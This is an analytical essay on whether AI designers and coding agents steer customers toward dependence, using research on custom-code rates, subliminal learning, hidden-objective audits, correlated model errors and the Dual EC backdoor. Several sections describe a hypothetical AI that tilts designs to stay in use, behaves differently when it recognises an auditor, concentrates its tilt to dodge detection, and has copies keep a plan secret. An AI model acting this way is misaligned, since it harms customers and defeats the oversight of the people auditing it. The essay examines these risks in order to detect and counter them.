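Coding agents are also writing more custom code for jobs that an existing product could do. *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated Amplifying's earlier survey of Claude Code's default tools with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote custom code in 11% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 13.7%, compared with 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The change was largest for caching, which is storing copies of frequently used data so that a program runs faster. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so 57% of the time.

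Like the earlier survey, this one has no human comparison group, so it can't show how large a tilt is. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in this result, because software companies that fear losing customers to custom code have more reason to buy its service.

Custom code does not necessarily make the owner dependent on the AI. For 53 of its 163 custom pieces, Fable 5 named a product that could replace the piece, and it often kept the custom code separate from the rest of the program so that a developer could easily swap it out. For all 16 custom caches, it named Redis, a widely used product. In another project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because only a person could open an account with the supplier, but it arranged the code so that switching to the supplier's product later would require replacing only one file.

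A short custom cache with a clear replacement may leave its owner freer than a contract with a supplier would. The other 110 custom pieces came with no named replacement, although some did jobs so simple that nobody would need to buy a product for them. These were also test projects, so no owner had to try replacing a custom piece. A program that controls a whole pumping station would be much harder to replace than a cache.

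### Dependence on one AI or on AI in general

A team that uses an AI to maintain its code does not necessarily need the AI that wrote it. The team could depend little on that particular AI even if people could hardly do the work without any AI.

In each of the invented examples below, the AI designer can repair a fault in a town's controller for £2,000. The town's dependence on the designer is how much more it would pay for the cheapest alternative, whether that is another AI or people working without AI. Its dependence on AI in general is how much more it would pay to use people instead of the cheapest AI.

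| Who can easily understand the program | Cost with another AI | Cost with people alone | Designer dependence | Dependence on AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and any AI | £2,500 | £3,000 | £500 | £1,000 |
| Any AI, but not people | £2,500 | £10,000 | £500 | £8,000 |
| Only the AI designer | £9,500 | £10,000 | £7,500 | £8,000 |

If any AI can understand the program, the town can get quotes from several AI companies, and competition will limit what the original designer's company can charge. If only the designer can understand it, that designer's company could charge up to £9,500 before the town would save money by going elsewhere. Either way, the town would have trouble if it lost access to AI altogether, or if it wanted a person to check that a repair was safe.

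Most of the evidence concerns the gap between people and AI. Borg and colleagues timed people working without AI, but not the AI assistants on the same changes. Lyu and colleagues found that some teams rely on AI for repairs, but they did not compare the cost of using different models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent that wrote the requirements and the one that changed the code normally used the same model, and they started with programs people had written.

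Even a town that returns to the same company may not get the same designer. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that when a company updated its model, their software could behave differently even though they had changed nothing. After five years, the company that designed a pumping station will probably offer a different model, which may have no more information about the station's program than a rival's model would. The company's main advantage might then be its records, such as the original specification and its discussions with the town. A town could remove much of that advantage by requiring copies of the records before it approves the design.

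### Letting models maintain each other's programs

An experiment could measure designer dependence directly by having models exchange programs. Two models from different companies, A and B, would each write a program for the same set of specifications. Each model would then make the same later changes to both programs, without being told who wrote them. Suppose the average times, in minutes, were as follows:

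| Program written by | A makes the change | B makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 |
| B | 14 | 16 |

The owner of A's program would have to wait eight minutes longer if B made the change. But B is also slower in general, with an average of 17 minutes over the two programs compared with 12 for A. That accounts for five of the eight minutes. The remaining three are the advantage of working on one's own code. If $T_{AB}$ is the time B takes to change A's program, the calculation is:

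$$\text{own-code advantage}=\frac{T_{AB}+T_{BA}-T_{AA}-T_{BB}}{2}=\frac{18+14-10-16}{2}=3$$

Under the definition used here, all eight minutes count as designer dependence. But a better model from B's company could remove the five that come from B's lower speed, and might not remove the other three. To win A's customers, B's company would need to know which problem to work on.

A model may have an advantage in maintaining code it wrote, because it may find its own habits of naming and organisation easier to follow. But unless the agent's software keeps a record of earlier work, the model has to read the program afresh each time, as another model would. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that an agent tended to add new conditions to long blocks of code instead of reorganising them, even if it had written the code.

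The experiment would need about 60 specifications to detect an own-code advantage of 20% with 80% power, if the advantage, measured with natural logarithms of the times, had a standard deviation of 0.5 across specifications. The programs should be large enough to be hard to understand at a glance, and the models shouldn't know about the later changes when they write the programs. The researchers should also check that the changed programs still work, since a fast repair shouldn't count as a success if it breaks something else.

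Professional developers should make the same changes, some with AI and some without. The set should also include programs that people wrote to the same specifications, which would show whether AI-written programs are harder for outsiders to change than ordinary ones. Researchers could also give half of the outsiders the original designer's notes. If the notes removed most of the gap, a town could protect itself by requiring them in its contract.

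A simpler version could adapt Chen and colleagues' tasks. One model would work on a project for the first ten rounds, then either continue or hand over to another model for the last ten. People wrote most of the code in those projects, so the test would probably underestimate the dependence created when an AI writes a program from the beginning.

### Replacing a program instead of repairing it

A town may not need anyone to understand an old program if an AI can easily write a new one. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study expected developers to keep the specification, the tests and the necessary tools, and have an AI regenerate the program with the latest libraries when needed. Of the survey respondents who rated this approach, 67.1% considered it effective, a larger share than for handing repairs back to an AI. Storey similarly suggests that a team could regain its understanding of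 a feature by having an agent rewrite it with different tests or a new design.

AI could also make it cheaper for another firm to take over the existing program. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' trial, the median time for developers who used AI on an unfamiliar application was 30.7% shorter than for the others. These developers had said beforehand that they preferred working with AI, so others might gain less. If AI reduced a town's £60,000 switching cost by the same proportion, the largest yearly surcharge the town would tolerate with 15 years left would fall from £5,800 to about £4,000. If the reduction were 90%, that surcharge would be less than £600, and the designer's company would have little leverage over the town.

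The price of a new program does not include the cost of finding out what the old one did. The new program only has to meet the written specification and pass the recorded tests. If nobody recorded why the controller waits four minutes before starting the second pump, the new program might omit the delay, pass every test and burst the old pipe in a heavy storm. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that much of the knowledge about a project is never in the code or the documents, so an agent can't find it by searching them.

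The town could run the old and new programs on the same recorded data and compare what they do. That would reveal the missing delay if the data included a time when the second pump had to start, but somebody would still have to decide whether the delay mattered. The next AI designer would also replace the first designer's choices with its own on everything the specification leaves open, from the log format to the time server.

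The low cost of rewriting software also helps much less with the rest of the station. A town could load a new controller program overnight, but if the designer had chosen an unusual pump that only fits a chamber of a particular shape, the town would have to keep buying that pump or rebuild the chamber.

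## Whether steering requires intent

Steering, as defined earlier, needs only tilts that move the total in one direction, so it doesn't require intent. An AI designer could choose an unusual pump, or custom controllers for 55% of its stations, without anyone wanting the towns to depend on the designer. A town that has to rebuild a pump chamber because of such a choice may suspect that somebody planned it. Intent could still affect how far the total moves and how easily people can correct it.

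### Four sources of the same tilt

The simplest source is the training data, the text and code from which a model learns. Engineers have little reason to publish the few settings a standard controller needs, but some post the whole programs that custom controllers require. Custom controllers might therefore make up a larger share of public code than of the controllers towns use, and a model that learned from that code might choose them slightly too often.

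Training also rewards some answers over others. Suppose an early version of the AI designer had no tilt and gave 1,000 towns custom controllers and 1,000 towns standard ones. Of the towns with custom controllers, 66% return to the company for later work, compared with 54% of the rest, because few other firms can work on custom controllers. The company treats a returning customer as a sign of a good design and trains the next version only on those towns' stations. Of these 1,200 examples, 660, or 55%, have custom controllers. The new version learns a five-point tilt toward custom controllers, although nobody at the company has thought about controllers.

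The company could also build in the tilt deliberately. It might sell maintenance, or take a fee from a firm that writes controller software, and secretly instruct the designer to use a custom controller at one in ten of the sites where it would otherwise have used a standard one. That would change the controller at 100 stations out of 1,000. In a milder version, the company discovers a tilt that came from the training data, sees that it is profitable and doesn't correct it.

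Finally, the AI might have an aim of its own, such as staying in use. Here, having an aim means only that the AI chooses designs because of the results it predicts, whether or not it is conscious. It could work out that towns with custom controllers will find the AI harder to replace, and switch the same one site in ten to custom controllers for that reason.

In every case, 1,100 of the 2,000 towns get custom controllers, and a portfolio audit gives the same result. An investigator needs other evidence to identify the source.

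| Source of the tilt | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Models that learned from the same data have the tilt before any further training |
| Rewards in training | The tilt appears or grows after a particular stage of training |
| The company's choice | Contracts, staff messages or hidden instructions mention it |
| An aim of the AI | The tilt disappears when a custom controller would no longer keep the AI in use |

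The sources can also combine. A firm that sells controller software could fill the web with examples of it, so that an AI designer trained on them would favor that software. The firm would then have intended the tilt, but the AI and the company that made it would not have.

### Patterns that spread without a plan

The second half of *What failure looks like* gives a general reason to think that intent is unnecessary. Christiano describes "influence-seeking" patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which tend to expand their own influence and will come to dominate a large system unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back. The custom controller is a simple pattern of this kind. It brings towns back to the company, so the next round of training includes more of those towns. If the return rates stay the same, each round multiplies the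 odds by 1.22, as in the earlier example of full feedback.

Christiano was mainly worried about a more capable model, one that understands the world and actively seeks influence. Such a model would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so training would not remove it. He did not know how often training would produce such a model. Many different goals would give a system some reason to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But developers build models by gradually modifying ones that work, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to improve its score. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

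He expected these systems to start out useful and apparently harmless, for example by making sensible recommendations so that more people would consult them. An honest designer would do the same, so early detection is difficult. If customers give more work to designers that seem straightforward, they also reward any designer that has learned to appear that way.

The spread of custom controllers requires only selection, while Christiano's catastrophe requires systems that change their behaviour once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Selection is enough for steering, but only with repeated rounds and a difference in results. The custom share would not grow in this way if both kinds of town came back equally often, or if the company trained its designer on engineers' ratings instead.

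### Robert Moses's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made the broader claim that physical objects can embody relations of power. His best-known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways, or landscaped roads, on Long Island. Robert Moses directed the building of parks and roads around New York for decades. According to Winner, he had the bridges built too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers, many of whom had no car. If so, the bridges kept his policy in effect long after he left office.

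The sociologist Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found little support for this story. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and with a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges could find no earlier source. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses and trucks, apparently with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been expensive and that Long Island already had good transport. Black families could reach the beaches by ordinary roads or by rail, although Jones Beach, the best known, stayed white.

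Joerges said that Moses, like nearly everyone in his social class, was a "structural racist", and noted that Moses had blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to two critics, Joerges (1999) denied setting out to disprove Winner's account.

The correction weakens both the evidence about Moses's motives and the claim that the bridges had an effect. A low bridge keeps nobody away if the law already bans buses from the road. But if the state lifted the ban, the bridges would still block buses, whatever Moses had wanted, because changing a rule is much cheaper than rebuilding 200 bridges. *The Public Thing* accepts Joerges's correction but argues that artifacts can have political consequences whether or not anybody intends them.

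Winner's article includes a better example of this, the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was so expensive that it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not claim that anyone had plotted against the small growers. The maker of the standard controller could likewise lose its market through a series of sensible purchases.

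### What a strategic designer could do

A strategic designer would choose each design partly for what it contributes to a larger result. The strategy could be the company's or the AI's own. Such a designer could have a much larger effect than one with the same average tilt but no plan.

One advantage of intent is that it lets a designer coordinate its choices. Unplanned biases may partly cancel out, as when the chosen controllers take longer to service but the pipes take less time. A designer that intended to keep the region's technicians busy could make every choice add work.

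A strategic designer could also concentrate its tilt where or when it matters most. Suppose towns order 2,000 stations a year for ten years, and the factory that makes standard controllers would close after any year with fewer than 950 orders. A designer with a constant five-point tilt would add 1,000 custom controllers over the decade. A strategic designer could match the firms for nine years and add only 100 in the tenth, which would almost certainly be enough to close the factory. Its tilt over all 20,000 stations would be only half a percentage point. Detecting a tilt that small would take roughly 78,000 stations, about 100 times as many as detecting a five-point tilt. Counting the tenth year separately would probably reveal the tilt, but too late to keep the factory open.

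Correcting a strategic designer is harder too. A town can correct an unplanned tilt by specifying a standard controller. A designer that wanted towns to depend on it could then move the dependence to the alarm software or the log format. It could also produce designs that matched the firms' whenever it recognised an auditor's request, though it couldn't change the stations already built.

None of these patterns would prove that a designer had a strategy. Training on returning customers would favour every property that brings customers back, so a designer's tilts could line up without anybody coordinating them. Stations in major cities may get unusual controllers because those stations have unusual requirements. A model may respond differently to an auditor's request because the request is shorter than a real one.

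But unlike selection, which can favour only what has worked before, a planner can act on a forecast. If the AI designer started adding custom controllers just after a newspaper reported that the factory was in trouble, and nothing in its training had rewarded a similar response, that would be much better evidence of a strategy than the 55% share.

### Copies that never communicate

An AI designer is not one engineer with a memory of every job. The company may run 2,000 separate copies of the model, one for each town, and no copy may see another's work. This sounds like a serious obstacle to a strategy, but copies can follow a simple rule without exchanging any messages. If each copy that would have used a standard controller switches with a probability of one in ten, the expected number of switches is 100, with a standard deviation of:

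$$\sqrt{1{,}000\times0.1\times0.9}\approx9.5$$

The country would therefore get between about 80 and 120 extra custom controllers almost every time. The copies share the same training, so if one reasons its way to this rule, the others may well do so too. They could even change the rule together on an agreed date, if each knows it, or in response to public news they can all read.

Adapting to one another is harder, because a copy that doesn't know how many others have switched can't make up for a shortfall. The copies might also settle on different plans. If three-quarters of them leaned towards custom controllers and a quarter leaned equally strongly towards standard ones, the expected surplus would fall from 100 to 50.

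The plan would also have to stay secret. If each of the 2,000 copies had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be $1-0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. But copies of one model are not independent, so they might all keep the secret. For the same reason, a question that got one copy to reveal the plan would probably work on many others.

Copies of the designer can therefore easily produce a small, steady tilt without communicating, but a campaign that responds to events is difficult unless they share some information. A catalogue of past designs, like the one in Drexler's scheme, would let each copy see what earlier copies had chosen, and an auditor with access to the catalogue could see those choices too.

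### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

The best-documented suspicion of a deliberate choice inside an approved design concerns Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys, and usually produce them with methods like this one, which stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long series. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the U.S. government, approved Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four options.

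Dual EC was a strange choice of random number generator. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe it as thousands of times slower than the alternatives, with output that was not quite random. European researchers had pointed out this bias before NIST approved the generator. It also relies on two fixed constants, and whoever generated them could have kept a secret that made later numbers predictable. An honest designer would have thrown the secret away, but the constants could be identical either way, so no test of the generator could show whether the designer had kept it.

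The National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. agency that intercepts communications, allegedly planted this weakness deliberately. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm this. Three months later, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its software libraries. Bernstein and colleagues think the available evidence strongly suggests a coordinated effort to design the method, publish favourable evaluations, influence the standards and pay software developers to use it. One would expect a strategic designer to behave this way, since a method affects far more people as the default in a widely used library than as an option that nobody selects.

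John Kelsey, one of the NIST standard's two listed authors, has said publicly that the NSA provided Dual EC. In 2004 he asked a colleague working on a related standard where one of the constants came from. The colleague replied that there was another way to generate it, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the alternative would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret. Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. Even so, dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC.

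The NSA has never publicly said whether it kept the secret. Michael Wertheimer, a recently retired senior NSA official, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the method "regrettable", according to Threatpost's *NSA Official*. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* asks why Wertheimer didn't say whether the constants had a back door.

NIST's approval of Dual EC lasted more than seven years, until NIST advised against using it in September 2013. NIST (2014) then removed the method from a draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the public's loss of confidence. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version, so formal removal came about nine years after approval. According to NIST, experts who reviewed the case for its advisory committee found that weaknesses in NIST's procedures had allowed the method into the standard despite known concerns.

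Much of the delay came from treating the problem as a question of intent. In 2007 NIST told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret, so it would not withdraw the method. NIST didn't need that evidence to act, because it could easily have generated a new constant openly and recommended it in place of the NSA's, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. That would have protected users if the suspicion was correct and done little harm otherwise.

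Dual EC differs from the custom controllers because it was one standard that people copied, rather than a tendency across thousands of designs, and because its weakness would be a serious fault if anyone held the secret. But it shows that after experts publicly identify a suspicious choice, a standard can still remain approved for six more years because nobody can prove a motive.

### What is known about current AI models

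Catal and colleagues say that their VIBENCH results are not evidence of intent, or of any particular mechanism inside the models. They leave open for later research whether the causes lie in the training data, the design of the models or the way they generate answers. A deliberate policy of favouritism also fits some of the scores poorly, since two of the models used their own makers' services less than the reference group did when writing single programs.

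A tilt can pass from one model to another without anyone planning it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that contained anything else and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started out as a copy of the same model without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way.

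Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different original models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same internal settings, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about.

A new version of an AI designer might therefore inherit a tilt towards custom controllers by training on the old version's designs for road bridges, which contain no controllers. Removing every controller from the training data might not prevent this. But in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on a few places in the text where teacher models with different preferences would have written different things, and rewording the requests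 usually suppressed it. The inheritance is possible but unreliable, and neither study suggests that a model has used it on purpose.

Developers have also begun to publish assessments of whether their models have hidden aims. In its early 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible, partly because it did not believe the model had coherent, dangerous goals. This gives some reassurance about large schemes, but it is much weaker evidence against a preference for one of two acceptable controllers, because that preference would look like ordinary taste in any single test.

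How well auditors can find a hidden aim depends on what they are allowed to examine. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. Towns and outside auditors can usually only send requests too.

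Explaining the tilts that researchers have measured so far does not require assuming that the AI has an aim. Training data and rewards could account for all of them, although nobody has yet shown that they do.

### What intent changes

Intent matters most obviously for blame. If a tilt came from the training data and nobody knew about it, the company has at most been careless. Once an audit has revealed the tilt, leaving it in place is deliberate. A company that took a secret fee to favour custom controllers has deceived its customers, even if every station works. If the AI had an aim of its own, the people who built and deployed it would still be responsible for the precautions they took, so the towns wouldn't need to decide whether an AI can deserve blame.

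The remedies differ as well. For a tilt without a plan, a customer can specify the property or the company can retrain the model, and an auditor can count again. If the company built in the tilt, it has a reason to replace a corrected tilt with a new one, so customers would need to see its instructions to the model and any agreements with suppliers. An AI with its own aim would need replacing, and the company should avoid training the replacement on the old model's designs in case they pass on the aim. Some measures help whatever the source. For example, a manual that lets any competent technician repair a custom controller makes the town less dependent on the designer, and the town can ask for one without accusing anybody.

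Intent also affects how far people can trust earlier checks. After the reports about Dual EC, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, a member of NIST's advisory committee, wrote that other standards developed with the NSA needed critical review, according to Threatpost. Wertheimer accepted that the NSA's support for Dual EC had cast suspicion on the rest of its work on standards.

The same could happen to a portfolio audit. Suppose 40 of 1,000 properties have tilts, and an auditor tests 100 properties with a method that never misses a tilt. If she picks the 100 at random and the designer has no strategy, the chance that she finds none of the 40 is only about 1.4%, so a clean result is strong evidence that fewer than 40 properties have tilts. But if a strategic designer knew in advance which 100 she would test, it could confine its tilts to the other 900 and be certain to pass.

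She can protect the audit by drawing the 100 properties at random after the stations are built. The designer then cannot avoid them, and the chance of missing all 40 tilts is again 1.4%, whether or not the designer has a strategy.

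## Several AI designers as a check on one

Even a careful audit of sampled properties examines only one designer. The towns could also use several AI designers. They could divide the 2,000 stations among them, have several design the same station and compare the results, or have one review another's work.

### Dividing, duplicating and reviewing

Dividing the work among several designers weakens premise 3, that the effects of a tilt add up. If one designer leans towards custom controllers and another towards standard ones, their effects partly cancel. Dividing the work also spreads out the dependence in premise 5. If five designers with equal shares produced 1,100 custom controllers, about 220 towns would depend on each designer, and the switching costs would be £13.2 million per company instead of £66 million for a single company. But each town with a custom controller would still have to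 pay £60,000 to leave.

Getting a second design from another AI designer weakens premise 4, that approval does not reveal the tilt. If a town receives two designs that pass its twelve tests, one with a custom controller and one with a standard controller, it learns that its tests allow either and can ask which would serve it better. One pair provides almost no evidence of how often either designer chooses custom controllers over the long run, but pairs from many towns would show this.

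The town can still build only one station, so it has to choose among the designs, and choosing by majority vote can make a bias worse. If three designers each independently choose a custom controller with a probability of 55% at each site, at least two of them will choose one at about 57.5% of sites. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it exaggerates a preference that most of the voters share. Drawing lots among the designs would keep the rate at 55%.

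Reviewing also targets premise 4, but a reviewer who sees only one station has the same problem as the town's official, because a single custom controller is not unusual. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that any number of AI models still judge a product against a specification they did not write. A reviewer with the same twelve tests will therefore approve the same stations. The reviewer would be more useful if it listed every choice the tests leave open, then tried a repair without the original designer's help. The trial repair would test premise 5 before the town commits itself.

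None of this changes premise 2, since each designer keeps its own habits.

### How much variety helps

Two designers' tilts are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Their correlation, *r*, is then 0. It is 1 if they always lean the same way by the same amount. Suppose *k* designers share the work equally, and each one's tilt has variance σ². The variance of the average tilt is the sum of *k* separate variances and *k*(*k* − 1) shared terms of *r*σ² each, divided by *k*²:

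$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

The factory that makes standard controllers needs 950 orders from the 2,000 stations. Suppose that tilts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The last column includes chance variation from station to station.

| Designers | Correlation (*r*) | Variance of the average tilt, relative to one designer | Typical surplus or shortage of custom controllers | Chance that orders fall below 950 |
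|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 82 | 28% |
| Very many | 0.6 | 0.60 | 77 | 27% |

Five independent designers would halve the risk to the factory, but five with a correlation of 0.6 would hardly reduce it. Adding more would make almost no difference, because the variance can't fall below *r*σ², where *r* is the correlation between designers and σ² is the variance for a single designer.

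The table leaves out any tilt that all the designers share, because the bell curve was centred on zero. If every designer leans five points towards custom controllers because public code contains more examples of them, the average tilt stays at five points however many designers share the work, and the factory would fall short almost every year.

### Programs written separately

Engineers used duplication long before AI could write programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form with two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much. The method gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

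The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

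But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from the two universities also had faults in common. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was sound and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that the method was useless.

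*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the main trial. If the 48 programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

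Switching to another agent system reduced shared failures only slightly. Among programs that failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. A group could not outvote a mistake that two or more of its members shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times in a million.

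*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that share was 24%. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request, so a town that asks one AI for five different designs is unlikely to get much variety.

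All of this evidence concerns wrong outputs, while a tilt is a pattern among acceptable ones. Two programs that fail on the same input might still keep their logs in different formats. However, the experiments show that having different authors, whether people or AI systems, is poor evidence that programs are independent.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in a much larger set of models. In one collection of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are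 tempting to everyone.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who compared the two models' answers would have caught almost none of these shared mistakes and would have had no obvious way to know that.

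Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they do so on 91%, they have achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

$$\frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.5$$

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

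Goel and colleagues also tested models as reviewers, which is closer to the reviewing arrangement. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

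Later results support the general finding, but how it changes with model capability remains uncertain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Disagreement among AI designers may therefore be more useful than their majority verdict, because it shows people what to check.

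*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecast errors. By the formula above, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Ten copies of a single model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that when writing programs, stronger models failed in ways that were *less* similar to other models' failures. The kind of task might explain the conflict, since there are only a few ways to get a multiple-choice question wrong but many ways to get a program wrong. AI designers' work is closer to writing programs, so the trend in multiple-choice tests may not apply to them. Either way, the number of providers is a poor measure of variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated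 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that somebody must repeat the measurement whenever a model changes.

### What Codex and Claude Code recommend

A comparison of two coding agents comes closer to measuring tilts, because it concerns choices with no single right answer. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for 12 kinds of software tool in five test projects, and collected 735 answers from each. The agents' most common choice was the same in seven of the 12 categories. It was custom code in six of those and Grafana, a product for examining logs, in the seventh.

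Codex and Claude Code differed sharply over some products that their own makers had bought. For feature flags, which let a company turn on a new feature for only some users, Codex recommended OpenAI-owned Statsig in 20 of 75 answers (27%). Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 answers but never made it the main recommendation. For running JavaScript programs, Claude Code chose Anthropic-owned Bun in 19 of 30 answers, and Codex in four. Ong cautions that this doesn't prove deliberate steering, since documentation or training data could have the same effect.

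In the feature-flag answers, the two agents differed in how often they recommended Statsig but shared a preference for custom code. If customers divided these projects equally between the agents, about 13% would get Statsig, half of Codex's rate. But custom code was the main recommendation in 40% of Codex's answers and 41% of Claude Code's, so its share would be about 40% however customers divided the work. Seven models from 2024 shared a similar default in relying on Google's speech recognition service.

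Ong did not measure what human developers would have chosen, so we can't tell whether the 40% is a shared tilt. He also classed an answer as custom code whenever the agent wrote a working program, regardless of which products it mentioned, and this may have raised the figure. The two agents' custom programs may have little in common internally. If so, customers who used both agents would still end up with a lot of custom code, but it wouldn't all depend on the same designer.

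### The costs of variety

Duplication used to be expensive, because *N* versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. AI has made the extra versions much cheaper, but somebody still has to check and compare them. If a second design and its checks cost £3,000 per station, duplicating all 2,000 would cost £6 million. Duplicating a random sample of 780 would cost about £2.3 million, and would be enough to detect a five-point difference under the assumptions of the earlier audit. A town could also duplicate only part of a station, such as the alarm software. Knight and Leveson expected that most projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions.

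Dividing the work creates a different problem, because the stations may not fit together. Five designers might use five log formats, which would require ten converters to translate between every pair. Technicians would have to learn five sets of controls and keep five sets of spares. But if each designer used a different time server, the failure of one would stop 400 stations instead of 2,000. The towns could keep much of this benefit and avoid most of the confusion by agreeing on one log format and standard connections, while letting the time servers and valves vary.

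The designers may also grow more alike without anyone planning it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that AI companies train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and tune their products against the same tests. They may also train on one another's output. Hidden traits have passed between models mainly when both started from the same base model, but any model that trains on published station plans can copy a preference visible in them. A correlation of 0.2 between two designers this year may therefore not hold once either is updated.

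Market concentration can undo the benefit even if the designers are independent. The variance of the national tilt then depends on the sum of their squared market shares. For five equal designers, the sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one designer has 80% of the market and four have 5% each, it is:

$$0.8^2+4\times0.05^2=0.65$$

That is almost as bad as five equal designers with a correlation of 0.6. A regulator that counted five companies would get the wrong impression.

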